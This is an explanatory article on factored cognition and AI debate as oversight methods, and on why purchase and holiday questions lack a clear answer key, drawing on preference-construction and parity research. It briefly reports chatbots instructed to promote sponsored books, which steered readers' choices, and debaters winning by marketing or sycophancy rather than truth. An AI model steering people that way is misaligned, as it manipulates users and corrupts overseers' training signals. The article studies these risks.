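# Product and purchase choices as test questions for factored cognition, and what can count as the right answer

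## Purchase questions in factored-cognition and debate proposals

Factored cognition is a method for answering a large question by splitting it into small ones. Each small question goes to a different person or copy of an AI model, with little of the overall context. In AI debate, a related method, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human decides which one won. AI safety researchers proposed both methods as ways to get reliable help from AI systems with more knowledge than their users.

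Explanations of factored cognition and debate often use a personal choice as an example, such as whether to have laser eye surgery, where to go on holiday or which of two products to prefer. These examples are easy to understand but awkward to use in experiments. The best answer depends on the needs of the asker, the person making the choice, so two people can ask the same question, with the same facts, and need opposite answers. An experiment also needs a ground truth, a record of right answers for scoring the method, and nobody keeps one for personal choices. The candidates are the asker's later satisfaction, the choice the asker would make after informed reflection, the verdicts of expert reviewers, and the option that best meets needs the experimenter assigned in advance.

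### How the methods work

Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a person who has 100 assistants, each of whom has another 100. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, presented a procedure based on this idea in May 2018. Each participant opens a workspace containing a single question and can take notes, reply, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different participant in a fresh workspace, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Each person works for a short time, such as 15 minutes, so nobody comes to understand the whole problem. Ought hoped to train AI models on the recorded steps so that the models would choose steps people would endorse after deliberation.

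Until March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments produced answers by decomposition. Ought then introduced a variant called factored evaluation, in which experts supply two finished answers and participants split up the work of deciding which is better. The judge is the person who must choose between the answers with limited knowledge. Ought reasoned that if experts can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from fragments, and that checking is often easier than solving, as with a completed Sudoku. Comparing two answers also yields a reward signal for training a model.

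Debate also has a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines it as a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. A debate judge usually reads the entire exchange, whereas factored evaluation gives separate steps to separate judges.

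### The laser eye surgery question

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, gave the fullest account of a personal choice as a target for these methods in a June 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Ought (2019) summarised the talk with two open-ended questions, one about getting a medical procedure and one about the risks of deploying an AI system. Stuhlmüller later commented that he probably endorses his written notes more than what he said in the talk.

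Stuhlmüller asked the audience to imagine someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser surgery. A really good answer would take into account the person's preferences as well as facts such as the likely complications. Plenty of experts, human or machine, have the relevant knowledge, but in Stuhlmüller's scenario they care only about the score the asker gives their answer, not about the asker. The score means payment for a human expert and a reward signal for a machine. The problem is to arrange the exchange so that these experts become as helpful as one who did care about the asker. He thought a full solution would need more assumptions about the experts, but that this version was a good place to start.

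Suppose one expert answers no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another answers yes, because over ten years the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. The asker cannot tell which answer is better. Waiting for results does not always help. Stuhlmüller noted that the outcomes of charitable projects can take ten years or longer to arrive and still need interpretation. The asker cannot simply check the reasoning either, because the experts know more than the asker does, which is the reason for consulting them.

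His solution was to look for questions that the asker can check, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. If one expert lists appearance, cost and risk of complications while another lists fraud and cancer risk, the asker can open the posts and see which expert summarised them properly. The asker can check the factors in the most recent clinical trial the same way. Harder questions then build on these, up to "Given how the options compare on these factors, what decision should I make?" If the asker can reward honest answers at each level, the experts should also have an incentive to answer the original question honestly.

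The easy questions in this scheme are all about documents. The asker's preferences enter at the last step, where someone has to weigh a small risk of complications against years without glasses. Stuhlmüller said only briefly that this step could be broken down too, so the scheme includes a clear account of how to verify facts but not of how to combine them for a particular person.

Earlier in the talk, he contrasted tasks whose success anyone can judge from the outcome with open-ended tasks, where most of the work is figuring out what counts as doing well. The first kind includes winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue and persuading someone to buy a book. The open-ended kind includes designing a great board game, increasing the value a company creates for the world and finding a book that helps someone. Both book tasks may end in the same sale, and a shop's records would show only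 that the customer bought the book, not whether it helped. An adviser scored on sales would therefore have reason to get better at selling.

The target tasks in Ought's earlier *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* also include a detailed analysis of the pros and cons of two products, alongside investing $100,000 for the greatest social good. Ought defines a better solution as one that more closely matches the interests of the person who posed the task, including any preferences about how the solution is produced. It warns that rewarding a system for solutions that seem good will not by itself teach the system to produce good ones.

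### Alaska or Bali

The holiday example serves the same purpose for debate. In the version by Irving and colleagues, Alice answers the question "Where should I go on vacation?" with Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, these two moves are enough. Here y ≻ x means that the judge ranks y above x. Bob defeats Alice's answer x whenever he can name some y with y ≻ x, so Alice is safe only if the judge ranks no destination above hers.

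Further moves matter because the judge may rank two places wrongly when a fact is missing. Bali sounds warmer than Alaska, so Bob leads. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge would have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service. Alice also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and she concedes by switching.

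*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article in the online journal *Distill* that called for debate experiments with people in all the roles, gives a second version. The debaters are parts of a personal assistant that already knows people's values. Besides the passport exchange, the article includes one about climate, in which Red proposes Alaska and Blue proposes Bali. Red objects that Bali is far too hot, and Blue replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue answers that it is January.

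A stranger could check the date and how long a passport takes to process, but only the traveller can confirm that they prefer heat to cold. The example works because the traveller is also the judge, which would not be the case if an experimenter hired someone else to judge.

Both dialogues are invented illustrations, and neither comes with an independent record that Bali was the right choice. In the *Distill* version, Bali counts as correct because a win between strong debaters is evidence that every other line of argument would also have favoured it. That is a reasonable way to use debate once people have grounds to trust it. As a test it would be circular, since the method under examination would supply its own answer key. (It also takes for granted that one destination is best, which is open to dispute.)

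### The experiments Ought ran

Ought's own experiments used questions about texts. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on SAT reading-comprehension questions. In most sessions participants had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought described the sessions as exploratory and drew no firm conclusion about whether factored cognition works, though it came to prefer limiting how much participants read over limiting their time.

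Ought's factored-evaluation experiments of 2019 adopted such a limit. They asked judges what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. A judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it gave answers, one honest and the other wrong but plausible enough to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and each question produced a new pair of answers for a new judge to assess by the same procedure. Experts could lie about anything except quotations and their position in the text, so the chain of questions could end in a quotation that the judge could trust.

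Stuhlmüller demonstrated the same design with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One answer was that the plan had fundamental flaws, and the other was that it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. An argument for the second answer was that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat from the material. Further questions led to a quotation showing that the programme's makers built a small boat but doubted the idea would work at full scale. A judge who knew nothing about the project could settle that point by reading the quotation.

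Ought reported in 2019 that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably on such texts. Participants made avoidable mistakes, and many of their strategies suited only the rules of this game. The trees of questions also grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments by 22 people, without reaching a verdict.

In 2020, Ought ran a more controlled experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. That judgement was the ground truth. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. At least four judges assessed each step of the case. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought took a chosen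 percentile of the estimates for each step and accepted the claim only if every step passed a chosen threshold.

Ought analysed 49 of these claim trees at three depths. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and a case that also had subclaims at depth 2. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more trees. For each depth, the results below use the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true.

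| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for a rule that rejected every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended not to notice what the quotations left out. For example, they could accept that a film was about high-school activists from quotations about "kids" and "brats", when the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle.

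Part of the problem was that the answer key was uncertain in places, even though the text was fixed and the expert had read all of it. Under those same settings, Ought traced 12 rejections of true claims and found that the truth of the claim was ambiguous in five of them. It also judged that three of the nine false claims that were accepted were not necessarily false.

### Why text came first

Album and film reviews exist largely to help people choose what to pay for, but Ought asked only what the reviewer thought. The review contains the answer to that question, and the answer is the same for every judge. The answer to "Should I see this film?" would have depended on each judge's taste as well, so no passage in the review could have settled it.

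*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the general reason for such a choice. People want to use debate where no other source of truth exists, but an experimenter cannot measure whether it worked in those cases. The paper therefore recommends starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Its conditions for a useful test include a known true answer, plausible false answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts the judge can check. A hidden text easily meets all of these, because debaters become experts in the time it takes to read an article and the judge can verify quotations from it.

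Language models were also not yet good enough for debates in words, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), so the company began with images. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, one to help it and one to mislead it. The digit's label was the ground truth. With six pixels chosen by the programs, the classifier named the digit correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for six random pixels. OpenAI postponed debates over value-laden questions, in which the judge's own biases play a part.

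Stuhlmüller likewise called the laser eye surgery question a challenging starting point. He wanted to widen the knowledge gap between asker and expert, for instance by giving the experts a whole book to read, and to make the questions more subjective, "eventually" reaching the surgery question. AI models can now debate fluently in ordinary language, which removes the technical obstacle, but there is still no answer key.

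### Purchase questions in experiments up to 2026

No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to have tested factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate on real people's purchase questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate studies, which used reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning and some subjective questions. Its own experiments used true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had established in advance which statements were true.

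Work on training models through debate has also focused on questions with a correct answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is told to decide whether a final answer is correct and may accept well-known undergraduate mathematics results without proof. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, but the judge was an AI model, and the study measured how persuasive the debaters were. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and similar proposals work at all on open-ended research tasks.

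Real purchase requests do appear in research on product advice, a neighbouring field. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) uses requests for cars, laptops and headphones from Reddit, and for software and hardware from the question site Stack Exchange. It divides advice into stages, from reading the request through listing and filtering candidates to making a final choice, and describes 19 ways it can go wrong. This resembles factored cognition, but the paper uses the stages to diagnose a model's advice and does not assign them to separate judges.

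Hallak and colleagues' data also show that outsiders can verify little of this advice. They checked 3,129 car recommendations against explicit requirements about transmission or driven wheels, and confirmed that 356 met the requirements and 34 broke them. The other 2,739 fell into neither group, many for lack of evidence. Comparing recommendations with other people's online replies was no more helpful. Depending on the model and product, 14.7% to 27.4% of recommendations matched something in the replies, but a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because a reply may itself be poor advice and several products may suit. The comparison also doesn't include the askers' own verdicts.

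The experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to Stuhlmüller's book contrast, though it involved neither debate nor decomposition. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly designated as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of participants who used a search page that placed those books near the top, and by 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Participants could then keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The results measure precisely how often sponsored books were chosen, but they show little about whether the book was helpful.

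### Five tests for a ground truth

The *Distill* article requires a known true answer in a single line of a list. That is nearly enough for a passage of text, but for a purchase it covers several requirements, and an answer can meet some of them without meeting the others. A candidate ground truth should pass five tests.

1. It tracks what is best for the asker. A record of sales fails here, and so does a perfect summary of what a reviewer thought if the asker's tastes differ from the reviewer's.

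2. It is stable when repeated. If the same asker with the same needs and information gives one verdict on Monday and another on Thursday, an experiment that relies on either will partly score noise. Ought's ambiguous film claims show that even a text and a careful reader do not guarantee this.

3. The graded system cannot move it. Ought's malicious expert could choose which quotations to show but could not alter the review. A shopper's opinion offers no such protection. Salvi and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, yet no more confident that the book suited them.

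4. It arrives in time. Researchers need the verdict while they can still use it to compare methods or train a model. An outcome ten years away may be the most faithful measure of a decision about surgery and still be useless for this purpose.

5. It separates good advice from bad. A measure that comes out the same whatever the adviser recommends cannot rank advisers. The keep-or-cash choice illustrates the difficulty. Because the sponsored books were a random selection, the similar rates may mean that the promoted books suited people just as well, or that a one-dollar alternative is too crude to register the difference.

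## When the right answer depends on the asker, and when there is none

A ground truth can track what is best for the asker only if one option is best for them. Often one is, even if it differs between people, as when two people need different laptops and each has one that clearly suits them. But some askers have not decided what they want, and some options may be impossible to rank even for an asker who has. If a researcher records a single right answer in these cases, the experiment will mark some good advice as wrong.

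### Three laptops and a weighted score

An attribute is a feature on which buyers compare options, such as battery life. Suppose each option x has a score between 0 and 1 on each of n attributes, written v₁(x) to vₙ(x). The asker's weights, w₁ to wₙ, express how much they care about each attribute relative to the others. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The value of x to that asker is the weighted sum

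U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

and the right answer is the option with the highest value. An answer is preference-dependent if it is right under one asker's weights and wrong under another's while the scores stay the same.

The table compares three example laptops that cost the same. The asker gives speed a weight of s and splits the remaining weight equally between battery and portability.

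| Laptop | Battery | Portability | Speed | Value at s = 0.2 | Value at s = 0.5 | Value at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.575 | 0.77 |

A's value is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.4s, or 0.9 − 0.5s. B averages 0.35 on battery and portability, so its value is 0.35(1 − s) + 0.95s, or 0.35 + 0.6s. The two values are equal at s = 0.5. A student who carries the laptop between lectures and mostly writes essays might have s = 0.2, which makes A the right answer. A video editor with s = 0.8 should buy B.

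B beats C on all three attributes, so B has the higher value under any weights. C is therefore a dominated option, and nobody should buy it. But C beats A for the video editor, so an adviser who compared only A and C could recommend C to the editor in good faith.

The tie at s = 0.5 depends on splitting the remaining weight equally between battery and portability. If an asker puts half the weight on speed and half on battery, B wins by 0.675 to 0.65. If the second half goes to portability instead, A wins by 0.65 to 0.625. A researcher who recorded only that speed matters as much as everything else combined would not know which laptop to mark as correct.

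The formula also simplifies by using the same battery score of 0.9 for every asker, although someone who works beside a socket may get no benefit from the last five hours of battery life. And because the formula adds the scores, enough speed can make up for any other shortcoming, but some needs can't be traded off this way.

### Four kinds of purchase question

Some questions have the same right answer for everyone who asks. "Should I buy B or C?" is one, provided B and C have the same price, everyone prefers more of each attribute, and the table includes everything people care about. The last condition fails for a buyer who cannot stand B's keyboard.

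Other questions have a right answer because the asker states a requirement. Suppose the asker's editing program needs a speed score of at least 0.6. That rules out A, and B is still better than C, so B is right whatever the asker's weights are. Researchers can check such an answer without learning anything else about the asker, as Hallak and colleagues did when askers specified a car's transmission.

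If no requirement decides between A and B, stable weights can still decide. A's lead over B is 0.55 − 1.1s, which is 0.33 for the student. The student could come to care a good deal more about speed and still be right to buy A. For an asker near the tie, a small error in measuring the weights reverses the answer key, because A leads by 0.055 at s = 0.45 and B leads by the same amount at s = 0.55.

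The question has no single right answer if the asker's weights are unsettled or the options cannot be ranked. An asker's weight on speed could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the day and the wording of the question. Laptop A wins by 0.70 to 0.59 at a weight of 0.4, but B wins by 0.71 to 0.60 at 0.6, so recording either as the only right answer would be a mistake. C is wrong throughout that range, so an experiment could still mark down advisers who recommended it.

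"Which of these laptops should I buy?" has a definite answer for the student and may have none for someone else, so researchers need information about the asker, not just the wording of the question, to decide whether an answer key is possible.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Economic theories of rational choice assume that people can rank their options and that the ranking does not depend on how they are asked. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that contradict this. It concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, particularly when the choice is complex, important or unfamiliar, such as choosing a car or a surgical treatment. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) makes the same argument about shopping, saying that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can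 process only so much information, and that they build preferences with whatever strategy suits the task.

An experiment in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) shows how this can happen. In it, 202 students said what they would pay for one or both of two CD changers, machines that hold several music discs. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Every student learned that lower distortion means better sound. Some also learned that most changers on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%.

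| Told the usual range of distortion? | Models seen | Average price, 5 discs and better sound | Average price, 20 discs and worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | $228 | $204 |
| No | One | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range, those who saw both models offered more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one model, those shown the 20-disc model offered more. Hsee and colleagues explain that few people know whether 0.01% distortion is good or bad without something to compare it with, whereas most have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot. The reversal disappeared once students knew the range, so some preferences that look unsettled may instead reflect missing information that a good adviser could supply.

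Different groups of students priced each changer alone, so the result does not show anyone contradicting themselves. Slovic also reviews a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which individual gamblers did contradict themselves. They chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Of the gamblers who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one.

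People's answers to trade-off questions, a natural way to measure their weights, can also conflict with their choices. In another experiment Slovic reports, 67% of people preferred a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same options with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. If the same happens with laptops, a researcher who calculated weights from answers to trade-off questions could mark as wrong the laptop that the asker would choose.

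Economists who doubted these reversals raised the stakes and changed the procedures, but still found them. The reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people buy laptops under those conditions, and laser eye surgery is rarely repeated. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated experiments on a related effect. In an example from the original research, people saw 7 ounces of ice cream overfilling a small cup or 8 ounces in a large cup with room to spare. People who saw only one of the servings valued the smaller one more highly. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference summary of the replication, reports that the effect held in all three studies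 with 403 participants. The standardised effects ranged from 0.32 to 0.99, compared with 0.70 to 0.97 in the originals.

Asking for a price may give steadier answers than asking for a choice. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* suggests that questions about money make people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. But the answers would then partly reflect the market price rather than the product's value to the asker.

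Still, some people do have preferences. Someone who has carried a heavy laptop to work for three years probably knows how much portability matters to them. A researcher can look for such people by asking the same question in several ways and keeping only the askers whose answers agree, but this would exclude many of the people who most need advice.

### Options that nobody can rank

An asker may know what matters to them and still find that neither option is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out three common explanations. Some philosophers believe that a correct ranking exists but people cannot work it out. Others believe that the options are incomparable, meaning that no ranking exists. Still others believe that "better" is vague and that hard comparisons are its borderline cases. Chang proposes that the options may instead be on a par, meaning that they are comparable,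 but neither is better and they are not equally good.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang illustrates this with lemon sorbet and apple pie. Suppose someone tastes both and finds neither tastier. They add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but still find neither tastier. If the original desserts had been equally tasty, the improved pie would be tastier than the sorbet, so the originals were not equally tasty. Chang thinks two options are on a par when they have very different qualities but similar overall value, as two careers or two cities might.

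The weighted sum cannot represent this if the weights are exact. At s = 0.5, A and B each have a value of 0.65. If A's battery score rises from 0.90 to 0.94, its value rises to 0.66, which breaks the tie. But if the weight on speed could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the improved A still wins at one end of the range and loses at the other. An experimenter could therefore test whether an undecided asker values the two laptops equally by offering a small discount on one. If the asker remains undecided, the laptops were probably not tied, but the experimenter still can't tell whether they are on a par or the asker's weights are unsettled.

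Chang chose desserts because people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, so missing information cannot explain their hesitation. A student choosing a laptop, however, may hesitate because nobody knows how much video editing next year's courses will involve. Chang accepts that people facing hard choices usually lack some information, but argues that they can still be certain enough, given the stakes, that neither option is better. By the same reasoning, it is harder to be certain enough when the stakes are high, as with surgery.

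Philosophers also dispute the step from "neither better nor equal" to "on a par". In a laptop version of Chang's argument for this step, we start with a machine of A's type so poor that B is obviously better, then improve it in tiny steps until it becomes A. If no tiny step can make a comparable pair incomparable, A and B must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains one at a time.

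An experiment can go ahead without resolving this dispute. The answer key should accept both A and B and still reject C, whether laptops A and B are incomparable, on a par, or ranked in a way the researcher cannot record.

### The objection that there are too many right answers

One objection to using debate for open questions, such as "Where should I go on vacation?", is that they have too many right answers, because the traveller would sincerely endorse different destinations after different debates.

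1. Most people want several things from a holiday, such as wild scenery, good food and old temples.
2. How much each of these counts when they decide depends partly on which ones somebody mentions, and in what order.
3. The same traveller could therefore finish one debate feeling like an adventurer who belongs in Alaska, and finish another feeling like a history lover who belongs in Bali.
4. Each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict.
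5. A debater who cannot win on the facts, as Alice could not if Bali's passport problem had a solution, can still try to win by promoting the wishes that favour her destination. Her opponent can do the same.

The verdict may therefore depend on which debater is better at marketing, and training on such verdicts would make both debaters better at it. In the laptop example, the debater for A can win without misstating any score. If the judge starts at s = 0.55, B is ahead by 0.055. A vivid account of carrying B through airports might lower s to 0.45, which would put A ahead.

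The fourth premise is true by design. Research on constructed preferences supports the second, though those experiments mostly used hypothetical choices, and nobody in them argued the other side. The chatbots that promoted sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment changed real choices, but they also had no opponent. A second debater might cancel out much of the marketing's effect, but no experiment appears to have measured how much.

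The objection is strong because debate is supposed to work by making lies easy to expose, and marketing does not require lies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out the related weakness that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as the opponent argues for the right one. Both debaters can be sincere about Alaska and Bali. The paper says judge accuracy cannot be computed on its subjective questions. It still recommends testing debate on them, because poor training signals there could encourage bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

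The objection is much weaker where the asker's needs are firm. The debater for B can answer the story about airports by reminding the judge that they edit video for a living and never travel with the machine. No amount of marketing should persuade the judge to choose C once they have seen it next to B.

### Letting debaters admit ignorance

Irving and colleagues partly address this in the original debate proposal. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Alice could argue that nobody can answer the holiday question with confidence because Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including any that the judge considers incomparable with it. Irving and colleagues also hope that the most convincing arguments will be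 subtle points and not "misleading salesmanship", and they suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour when the other debater exposes it.

Admitting ignorance works well in their other example, a board game that may be too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. Alice says it is too long, the debaters play, and if Bob wins within 100 moves, she was wrong. The holiday question has no such test, because whether two advantages are comparable depends on the judge's view, which the debaters can influence. A debater who expects to lose on Bali's merits can try to exaggerate the ambiguity, and one who expects to win can try to play it down. They are then marketing a view of how ambiguous the question is instead of a destination. Punishing misleading statements does not prevent marketing either, since praising Alaska's scenery to someone who likes scenery is not misleading.

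Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debaters could admit ignorance too often or too rarely. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know, but researchers would notice if debaters did this constantly. They might not notice a debater who should have admitted ignorance and did not, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

"Ignorance" is also an odd word for a case where every relevant fact is known but the asker hasn't settled on weights. The answer "A if you care more about carrying it, B if you care more about speed, and C in neither case" would be more useful to the laptop buyer than an admission of ignorance, and a researcher could check that answer against the table.

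### A separate case for each option

Another proposal is to let a debater answer that the traveller could be convinced of either destination. In an ordinary debate this answer might lose even if it is true, because a judge persuaded by the first case may deny that the other could have succeeded. Factored evaluation could avoid this by showing the two cases to different judges. One tree of questions would present the best case for Alaska and another the best case for Bali. If both cases convince their judges, that supports the answer "either".

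The traveller still has to book something, and knowing that both destinations can be made attractive does not help. The judges would also be strangers, so what convinces them is weak evidence of what would convince this traveller.

A more serious difficulty is that separate trees recreate the conditions in which students valued the CD changers differently. Each judge sees one option alone and may rely on whichever attributes are easiest to evaluate in isolation. A good case for laptop C, with its speed score of 0.9, might easily convince a judge who never saw B. C could then come out as defensible as A, even though C is wrong for everyone. The CD-changer results suggest that telling the judges in every tree the usual range of each attribute would partly remedy this. Someone would still need to compare the options directly in the final step.

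### Predicting the effect of order

A further suggestion adds a third AI system that predicts which destination the traveller will choose, depending on which case comes first. Someone other than the traveller and the debaters keeps the prediction hidden from them and records the traveller's choice after the debate. Over many debates, researchers can check whether the forecasts are calibrated, so that choices given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and whether they distinguish travellers who choose Alaska from those who choose Bali.

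This could help researchers sort questions. If the forecast is an 80% chance that the traveller picks Alaska when the arguments for Alaska come first, but only 20% when the arguments for Bali do, the order probably determines the choice, and researchers could remove the question from any test that needs a single right answer. They could not check both forecasts on one traveller, who can hear the arguments for the first time only once, so they would have to assign the order at random across many similar people.

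The result may also depend on who speaks last. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, describes "unstable debates" in which every new argument is so persuasive that the judge always sides with the most recent speaker. The result then depends on when the debate stops, so a useful forecaster would need to know the debate's length as well as the opening order.

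In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes the goal as finding what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time and considering all the relevant arguments, an ideal he says nobody will fully reach. Under this ideal, the order of the arguments would not matter if every order eventually led a person to the same conclusion. But if preferences form partly during deliberation, two long and careful deliberations could reach different conclusions.

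Unlike the other replies, the forecaster supplies a recorded outcome against which to score a method. But the outcome is only that an argument persuaded the traveller. If the forecast gives Bali a 90% chance in either order, that may be because Bali suits the traveller better or because it is easier to advertise.

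## Carrying the asker's needs through a decomposition

An asker with firm needs can still get a wrong answer if the workers (the people or AI models who each answer one subquestion) don't know those needs. Factored cognition makes this likely because each worker sees only a small part of the problem. A quotation can supply the missing information when the question is about a text, but when it is about a purchase, the asker may be the only one who has that information.

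### A question tree for a laptop

The student who carries a laptop between lectures might ask, "Which laptop should I buy?" The table splits this question into six steps.

| Step | Example subquestions | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out the needs | What will you use it for? Which programs must it run? How much can you spend? | Only the asker |
| 2. List the options | Which laptops on sale fit that budget? | Anyone |
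| 3. Score each attribute | How many hours does each battery last? | Anyone |
| | How much would the extra hours help you? | Only the asker |
| 4. Weigh the attributes | How much speed would you give up for a lighter machine? | Only the asker |
| 5. Compare | Which laptop has the highest weighted sum? | Anyone |
| 6. Check for anything missed | Does the winner meet every stated requirement? | Anyone who has the list |
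| | Is there anything about it you would dislike? | Only the asker |

Decision analysts have long worked in a similar way. *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) lists the steps common to their methods: define the options and attributes, score each option on each attribute, assign weights, combine the results, and test how much the answer depends on the numbers.

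In Stuhlmüller's surgery example, the asker's preferences entered only at the end, but in the laptop tree the asker has to contribute at four of the six steps. The third step is the easiest to get wrong because it looks factual. Anyone can measure how long a battery lasts, but its score also depends on how much this student values those hours. A worker who doesn't find that out is scoring the battery for an average buyer instead. It also helps if one worker scores the same attribute for every laptop, since a figure can be hard to judge in isolation, as with the CD changers.

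A dispute over police ammunition shows the benefit of separating the two kinds of question. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet in 1974 and critics objected that the new one caused worse injuries. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish. Their answers amounted to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these attributes without deciding how much each mattered. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the attributes equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

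### Three ways to pass needs down the tree

Ought's *Asking subquestions*, part of a programming tutorial, instructs an AI model to split a question into two to five subquestions that each make sense without the original. For a question about the effect of creatine on cognition, the model's subquestions include what creatine is and what side effects it has. Little is lost by separating these from the original question, because their answers are the same for everyone. A worker could also answer "How long does A's battery last?" on its own, but could answer "Is A's battery good enough?" only with some way of learning what the student needs.

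One way is to send every worker a written profile of the asker. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model ask one question per turn and then write such a profile for a second assistant. Each entry has a name, a description, a value from 1 to 5 and the user's words that support it. Every worker starts from the same profile, but any mistake in it reaches all of them. The scale is a likely source of mistakes, because a requirement that the laptop run a certain program would score 5, the same as a strong preference the asker might give up for a better screen.

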